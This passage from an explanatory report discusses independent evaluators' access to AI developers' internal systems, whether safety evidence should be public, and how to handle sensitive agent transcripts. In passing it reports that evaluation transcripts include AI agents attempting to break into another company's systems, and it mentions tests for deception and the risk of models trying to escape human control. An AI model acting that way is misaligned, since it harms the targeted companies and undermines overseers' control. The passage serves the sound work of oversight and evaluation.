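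Some developers have since agreed to broader access. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that Anthropic opened internal systems to METR's researchers in October. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

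If only a few reviewers have access, no one else can check their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it. Cotra took part in the Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity.

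Publishing everything has risks. The Hugging Face transcripts include attempts to break into another company's systems, so releasing them in full could help attackers. Raw reasoning could help a competitor train its own model. Strict demands might make companies less willing to invite investigators. METR acknowledged that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

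Reviewers can avoid much of this conflict by asking only for the records they need to check a particular claim. They don't need the model's reasoning to check that no run reached the internet, but they may need it to find out why an agent attacked a company. Reviewers can read such sensitive records at the developer's offices, as METR did, and publish their findings with a list of what they had to leave out.

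Independent reviewers can then repeat the analysis at the same site, which is slower than downloading the data but avoids relying on one team. On-site analysis should rarely be necessary for the 500 repair tasks, because the code is public and the logs should contain little personal data. The developer could remove the access tokens and publish almost everything else.
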